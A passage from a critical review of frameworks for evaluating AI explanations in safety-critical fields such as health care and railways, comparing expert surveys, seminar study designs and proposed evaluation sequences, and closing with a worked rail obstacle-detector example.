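Sokol and Vogt also hope that separate tests will reduce the number of user studies. The developer of a new method for finding counterfactuals would only have to test the method's output, because researchers have already tested counterfactuals thoroughly with people. This seems too optimistic for safety-critical work. Sokol and Vogt themselves warn that the results of user studies often don't transfer to other settings, so a study of loan applicants would be little help in designing a display for train drivers.

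Parts that work separately can also fail together, as the correct SHAP scores and the short feature list did in the hazard-log example. Only a test of the complete display would reveal such a failure, and Sokol and Vogt recommend such tests too.

### Criteria for different uses

Liao and colleagues surveyed 35 experts in explainable AI and 32 crowd workers with investment experience. Participants rated the importance of 12 qualities of an explanation, from 1 to 5, for several uses. These are the combined averages for six of the qualities and two of the uses:

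| Quality | Supporting a decision | Auditing a model |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Openness about the explanation's own limits | 4.24 | 4.36 |
| Communication of the model's uncertainty | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| Ease of understanding | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Completeness | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| Agreement with what the user already knows | 3.43 | 3.27 |

An explanation is complete if it covers everything the model uses, or if it helps people understand many of the model's outputs. Completeness differed in importance between these two uses more than any other quality did, which makes sense because an auditor has to assess the whole model. Agreement with existing knowledge, which is close to plausibility, ranked ninth out of 12 for both uses.

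The survey is weak evidence about what safety-critical work requires. Nearly all the experts were researchers, and each considered one of five applications, including medical diagnosis. Their ratings did not differ significantly between applications, which Liao and colleagues gave as a reason for asking the crowd workers only about investment. But with about seven experts per application, the survey could easily have missed a real difference. The main finding, that the importance of each quality depends on the use, had a p-value of 0.038 among the experts. The test statistic printed beside it implies a far smaller p-value, so one of the two is probably a misprint.

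Liao and colleagues suggest turning the ratings into weights. An evaluator would score an explanation method on each quality, multiply each score by its weight and add up the results. This could be dangerous because, if the decision-support ratings served directly as weights, a method with no fidelity but full marks for the other 11 qualities would still get 91% of the maximum score. A safety team would do better to set a minimum fidelity score that high scores on other qualities can't offset.

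### The Dagstuhl seminar of 2025

Researchers have proposed far more criteria than anyone could test. At a seminar in spring 2025, Speith reported finding nearly 250 properties in 160 publications. In *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly describe how the participants tried to agree on a shorter list and on experiments that other researchers could reuse.

The participants defined seven criteria for evaluating explanations. Evaluators test fidelity and stability mainly on the model. They observe users to measure actual understanding, appropriate reliance and the joint performance of person and system, and they use questionnaires to measure perceived understanding and self-reported trust. The participants recommend checking an explanation's technical quality before studying its users, and then choosing criteria to suit the use.

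For audits, the framework selects actual understanding, fidelity, stability, self-reported trust and coverage (having explanations for as many cases as possible). It treats reliance and joint performance as irrelevant. These choices are questionable for a safety audit. An auditor's trust is not evidence that a system is safe, and if a hospital counts on explanations to help staff catch errors, the auditor needs to know how staff rely on them.

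The seminar also produced two medical case studies, both of them designs without results. In one, a nurse has to choose which of ten patients gets the only free intensive-care bed. She chooses on her own, sees the AI's ranking by urgency, and then chooses again. Some nurses see only the ranking, while others also see a counterfactual explanation, or a feature attribution that shows why the model ranks one patient above another. The AI's recommendations are right in 80% of cases, and the evaluators report results separately for right and wrong ones.

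This design includes the comparisons that many medical experiments lack, but it requires agreement on who should get the bed. The evaluators would also measure how far down the ranking the chosen patient was. This is only a rough guide to harm, because the patient in second place might be able to wait until morning or might die within the hour.

In the other case study, experts correct a model that grades tumours from images. Each expert sees 20 images, with or without explanations, and the model gets about three of them wrong. Developers then retrain the model on the corrections and check whether it has improved. The participants wanted few errors because they feared that more would destroy the experts' trust. However, three errors per person is little data on whether explanations help people find errors, so the study would need many experts.

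### Frameworks for critical sectors

*Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Amengual-Alcover, Jaume-i-Capó and colleagues, 2025) proposes XAIHealth, a fixed sequence for evaluating explanations in health care. A team using it first tests the explanations without users, then studies users' trust, and finally monitors the system in operation. Fidelity comes before trust because it doesn't matter whether people trust an explanation that misrepresents the model.

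The team tried the sequence on a neural network trained on 2,048 chest X-rays to detect pneumonia caused by COVID-19. The network was right 80% of the time, and heat maps showed which areas of each image had influenced its prediction. The team did not measure fidelity, because they considered none of the existing metrics reliable enough for a real model. For stability, where 0 is the best score and 1 the worst, the heat maps averaged 0.082, within the team's limit of 0.1. The team then measured two users' trust with three scores that also account for whether the model was right. A score of 1 on all three would mean complete trust, but the averages were between 0.06 and 0.20. The team concluded that the system was not ready for use and sent it back for improvement.

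The framework stopped an unready system, but under its own rules the evaluation should have stopped earlier. If trust is irrelevant without fidelity, a team that can't establish fidelity has no reason to go on to test trust. The average stability score is also less reassuring than it looks, because the standard deviation of 0.108 is possible only if at least one image scored more than twice the limit. Low trust may also have been a sensible response to a model that was wrong one time in five.

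The European project SAFEXPLAIN is developing explainable AI for cars, railways and space. According to HiPEAC's webinar announcement, *Explainable AI for systems with functional safety requirements*, the project combines safety management and software architecture with the design of individual AI components, and includes explanation methods from the start of development. Including them early should help, because engineers can still change the model if an explanation reveals a fault. However, the announcement describes only aims and sets no level of fidelity or user performance that an explanation must reach.

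### Judging a system by its explanations

In *Explanation as Evaluation*, Groth, Cochez and colleagues (2026) propose using explanations to evaluate the AI system itself. They define the system's performance as the combined quality of the explanations it gives for its outputs. They expect explanations to be widely available because the EU's AI Act refers to explainability, and because standards bodies, including working groups of the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI, are developing standards that include explanation. The approach is attractive when nobody yet knows the right answer, for example when a system predicts whether a clinical trial will succeed.

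For their proof of concept, Groth and colleagues used the description of one trial that compared INM-176, an experimental drug for Alzheimer-type dementia, with the standard drug. They asked language models to explain why INM-176 was more effective. Some explanations were meant to be sound and coherent but unclear and unpersuasive, and others were meant to be the reverse. Different language models then graded each kind from 1 to 5, first with no assigned role and then as lay readers.

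Graders with no assigned role recognised soundness, giving 4 to the explanations meant to be sound and 1 to those meant to be unsound. Their persuasiveness scores were the reverse of what was intended, with 3 for the explanations meant to be unpersuasive and 1 for those meant to be persuasive. Groth and colleagues nevertheless report that the graders identified the intended qualities in almost all cases. One model in the role of a lay reader gave the unsound explanations 3 for soundness and 4 for persuasiveness, which suggests that the choice of judge could decide the result.

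The main problem is that a good explanation can accompany a wrong output, and a better grader would not solve it. All the explanations in the proof of concept defended the same claim about the same drug. By the proposed definition, the system would perform well with one explanation and badly with another, even though the correctness of its output had not changed. The experiment shows that a grader can detect some planted flaws. To show that explanation quality indicates performance, the researchers would have to grade explanations for many outputs whose correctness they could check. Jin and colleagues found modest correlations between plausibility and the quality of the model's decision, which suggests that the link may be too weak for safety-critical use.

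Peter Clark offered a better defence in his talk at the Dagstuhl seminar, which Stumpf and colleagues summarise. He treats an explanation as an argument that the conclusion is valid, regardless of how the model reached it. If the premises are true and the conclusion follows from them, the conclusion must be true. But someone has to check the premises against the world, whereas Groth and colleagues count an argument as sound if its premises are merely plausible. Predictions also rarely follow strictly from what people know, so a drug trial can fail even when every statement about the drug is true.

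### The frameworks side by side

The table also includes Gigiu's clinical safety framework, the admissibility criteria of Priyadershi and colleagues, and MQG4AI, the quality-gate template by Elia and colleagues.

| Framework | What evaluators judge | Who judges | How domain knowledge enters | Names a hazard? | Lifecycle stages | Trial on a real system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | The explanation or its effect on a task | Nobody, lay people or experts | Through experts, at the top level only | No | Not specified | None of its own |
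| Speith and Langer | Information, understanding and outcome | Metrics and users | Through the choice of users | No | Not specified | No |
| Sokol and Vogt | Algorithm, presentation and communication | Metrics, then users | Through the setting of the user study | No | Design and testing | No |
| Liao and colleagues | 12 qualities, weighted by use | Metrics and users | As one of the 12 qualities | No | Improvement, use and audit | No, opinion surveys |
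| Stumpf and colleagues | Seven criteria, chosen by use | Metrics, then users | Through expert participants | No | Improvement, use and audit | No, study designs |
| Amengual-Alcover and colleagues | Technical quality, then trust | Metrics, then medical specialists | Through the specialists' trust | No | From a trained model to monitoring | Yes, with two users |
| SAFEXPLAIN (HiPEAC) | AI components and their explanations | Not specified | Through safety standards | Not in the outline | Whole machine learning lifecycle | Use cases, but no results in the outline |
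| Groth and colleagues | The AI system, through its explanations | People or language models | Through the choice of qualities to grade | No | Design, deployment and continuous evaluation | No, one worked example |
| Gigiu | Evidence for safety documents | Safety team and clinicians | Through clinicians' expectations | Yes | Hazard identification to surveillance | No |
| Priyadershi and colleagues | The type of output | The researchers, using safety standards | Through safety standards | Yes | Seven, from hazard identification to investigation | Pilot on recorded driving clips |
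| Elia and colleagues | Design decisions and explanation quality | Development team | Through the team's entries | Records risks | Design to maintenance | Only its score for explanations |

The frameworks that identify a hazard include little or no testing of users' decisions, and the best designs for user experiments are in frameworks that don't identify one. A safety team could combine the two kinds by using the hazard analysis to decide which errors to count in a user study.

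### A rail obstacle detector under two frameworks

In a hypothetical example, a camera system on a train detects obstacles on the track and alerts the driver with a short text, such as "person on the left rail, 600 metres ahead". The driver then decides whether to brake. In the railway's simulator tests, 80 of every 100 alerts concern real obstacles and 20 are false alarms caused by shadows.

In Groth and colleagues' approach, reviewers grade the texts for soundness, coherence and clarity. The average is 4.5 out of 5, so they conclude that the detector performs well. The texts about shadows score as highly as the others, because "person on the left rail" is just as clear and plausible when nobody is there. A reviewer could check the video, but she would then be measuring the detector's accuracy directly and would not need the texts.

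An experiment based on the seminar's intensive-care design compares drivers who see the texts with drivers who get only an alarm:

| Per 100 alerts | Alarm only | Alarm and text |
|---|---|---|
| Driver brakes for a real obstacle | 72 | 77 |
| Driver ignores a real obstacle | 8 | 3 |
| Driver brakes for a shadow | 10 | 16 |
| Driver ignores a shadow | 10 | 4 |
| **Correct decisions** | **82** | **81** |

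Drivers now brake for 80% of the shadows instead of 50%, and they make slightly fewer correct decisions. By the seminar's criteria, the texts increase over-reliance without improving performance, so the developers should redesign them.

Neither verdict accounts for how much harm each error would cause. In the simulator, the texts prevent five obstacles from being ignored but cause six needless emergency stops, so they reduce total harm if ignoring an obstacle is more than 1.2 times as harmful as a needless stop. It surely is when the obstacle may be a person, so a hazard analysis would support keeping the texts.

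That conclusion may not hold on a real railway, where obstacles are rare. If only one alert in 100 is real and drivers respond at the same rates, the texts cause about 30 extra stops per 100 alerts and prevent only 0.06 ignored obstacles. They reduce total harm only if ignoring an obstacle is more than about 475 times as harmful as a needless stop. Drivers would also probably learn to doubt an alarm that was nearly always false, so the railway would need to measure their responses again at a realistic rate of false alarms.

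Both evaluations also leave out the obstacles the detector misses. The detector produces no text to grade when it misses a person, and the experiment covers only decisions that follow an alert. Drivers used to clear, confident texts might watch the track less closely. To test this, the railway would have to include simulated journeys on which the detector gives no alert for an obstacle, and compare how soon the drivers in each group notice it.
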